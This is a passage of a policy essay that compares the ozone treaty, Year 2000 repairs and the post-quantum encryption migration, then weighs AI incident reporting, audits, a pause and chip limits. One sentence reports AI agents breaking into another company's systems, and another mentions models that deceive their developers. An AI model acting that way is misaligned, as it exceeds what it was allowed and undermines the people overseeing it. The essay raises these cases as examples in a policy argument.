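Governments have still set deadlines for dealing with the quantum risk. A May 2022 memorandum under Joe Biden called for removing as much of that risk as feasible by 2035, according to FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI but tightened the quantum deadline for some systems. His order of 22 June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires agencies to protect key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031. MeriTalk's *OMB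 Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* reports that the remaining systems have until 2035.

From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must resist quantum attack, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Canada wants its high-priority federal systems converted by the end of 2031, and the EU's roadmap gives operators of critical infrastructure until the end of 2030. Under Britain's timeline, large organisations should finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

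An uncertain technology forecast clearly affected policy in this case, and the effect survived a change of party. But it is weaker than it sounds, because Trump's order sets no penalty for an agency that misses its date and depends on Congress for money. The order also tells officials to propose a rule requiring contractors to comply by the end of 2030, which would have more force.

Progress has been uneven. GAO audited 24 major agencies and found that only one had a full inventory of its vulnerable systems and none had tested the new encryption in its own systems, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*. Eighteen lacked the expertise to compile an inventory. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports that the audit covers February 2024 to September 2025, so it doesn't cover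 agencies' response to Trump's order. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that officials have put the cost for priority federal systems at about $7.1 billion, but most agencies admitted that their own estimates were not fully accurate.

The web has moved faster. By December 2026, 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, used post-quantum encryption. Only 18% of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites, supported it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. A handful of companies can update most browsers without users noticing, but thousands of organisations have to upgrade their own servers.

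The new standards may also need fixing. In 2022 two Belgian researchers used an ordinary computer to break one of NIST's remaining candidates in about an hour. In the days before 2 December 2026, Anthropic published AI-assisted research that, according to Otto, weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The company said this had no practical effect but left it somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, American security agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption in current use but do not create an "immediate and widespread threat".

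The announcement caused some confusion. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. But Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its deadline for complete migration from 2029 to 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. It could change the deadline within a day because it had spent years preparing.

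### Comparing the cases

| Condition | Ozone | Year 2000 | Post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available remedy | For spray cans, but not yet for most refrigerators | Yes, ordinary programming | Yes since 2024, but it may need replacing |
| Body responsible | Governments, through a treaty | Each owner, with a national coordinator | Budget office and cyber director in the US, NIST for standards |
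| Cost | $21 billion for the US by 2075 | About $100 billion for the US | $7.1 billion for priority federal systems |
| Who must comply | A couple of dozen producers, then their customers | Nearly every organisation with a computer | A few browser and cloud companies, then nearly everyone |
| What to measure | Tonnes produced and used | Systems repaired and tested | Systems converted, but inventories are incomplete |

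These cases don't offer officials a formula for success, because the year 2000 repairs cost the most and involved the most people, yet organisations finished them on time. They did so because the owner of a faulty payroll system would suffer when it failed. A chemical company that released CFCs harmed mostly other people, so a treaty was needed to make it stop. The size of the task seems to matter less when each organisation is protecting itself.

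A warning could also change policy before a complete remedy existed. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, nobody was selling a good replacement for the gas in refrigerators. DuPont worked on substitutes when it expected regulation and slowed down when it didn't, so the treaty helped to create the substitutes it depended on.

All three responses had someone in charge and a unit that people could count. In 1998, Koskinen had the president's backing and a quarterly list of systems that still needed repair. By contrast, GAO's 2007 request for a coordinated strategy on peak oil led to a conference session.

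But these cases were chosen because governments acted, and a condition they all share may be just as common among failures. European fisheries ministers had a remedy (catching less), clear responsibility, an agreed measure in tonnes, and only about two dozen governments to satisfy, yet they still usually exceeded the scientific advice. Climate policy also has a treaty and a measure in tonnes, but emissions kept rising. The five conditions therefore don't guarantee action, and three cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary or how much each contributes.

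Of these cases, only the ozone treaty has measurements showing that it prevented most of the harm. Some of the year 2000 repairs may have been unnecessary, and the new encryption won't face a real test until somebody builds a quantum computer that can break the old kind.

Comparing responses within the encryption case gives slightly better evidence than comparing the cases with each other, because the browser companies and the federal agencies received the same warning and had the same standards available. The change happened quickly where a few companies could make it for everyone. This comparison is still rough, since updating a browser is easier than replacing an old government system.

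### What this suggests for AI measures

Incident reporting meets the conditions best, because a company has to fill in a form, a state office can receive it, and perhaps a dozen developers train the most capable models. The hard part is deciding which incidents to count. California's law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and no one was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An attack like that would have to qualify under another clause, such as the one on models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers could fix this by broadening the definition, but companies would then file more reports about trivial faults.

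Audits involve the same few companies and would cost them little compared with a data centre. But financial auditors check accounts against published rules, and AI has no accepted standard for when a model is safe enough to release. Evaluators can test whether a model can write malicious code, for example, but they can't tell a regulator how much of that ability is too much. The White House accord leaves the work to internal and external auditors, so no public body has the role that NIST has in encryption. Congress could still begin with a modest standard and let a scientific panel tighten it every few years, as the ozone treaty's members did.

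An AI pause compares much less favorably with the CFC phase-out, even though stopping is technically simple and few companies would have to stop. DuPont could sell another gas, but an AI company that stops training has no substitute product. No single body has authority over both American and Chinese developers. Customs officers can stop CFC cylinders at the border, but they can't stop people from using a model trained abroad over the internet. The largest difference is that the United States stood to benefit from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, whereas pausing AI alone might simply let China overtake it.

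A limit on the supply of advanced chips would avoid some of these problems. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs, so the market is even more concentrated than the one for CFCs was. Officials can also count chips. But a limit would not affect the chips that companies already have, and neither TSMC nor ASML has a replacement product to sell.

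Mosca's inequality shows another way AI is the harder case. Spies can copy secrets today, so officials have a reason to hurry even if a quantum computer is distant. Most AI measures have nothing equivalent to *x*, so the argument for starting now rests on whether *y*, the lead time, is longer than *z*. An auditing standard begun in January 2027 would be ready at the end of 2034 if it took eight years to write, as the encryption standards did. By Toby Ord's figures, transformative AI has a more than one in three chance of arriving first.
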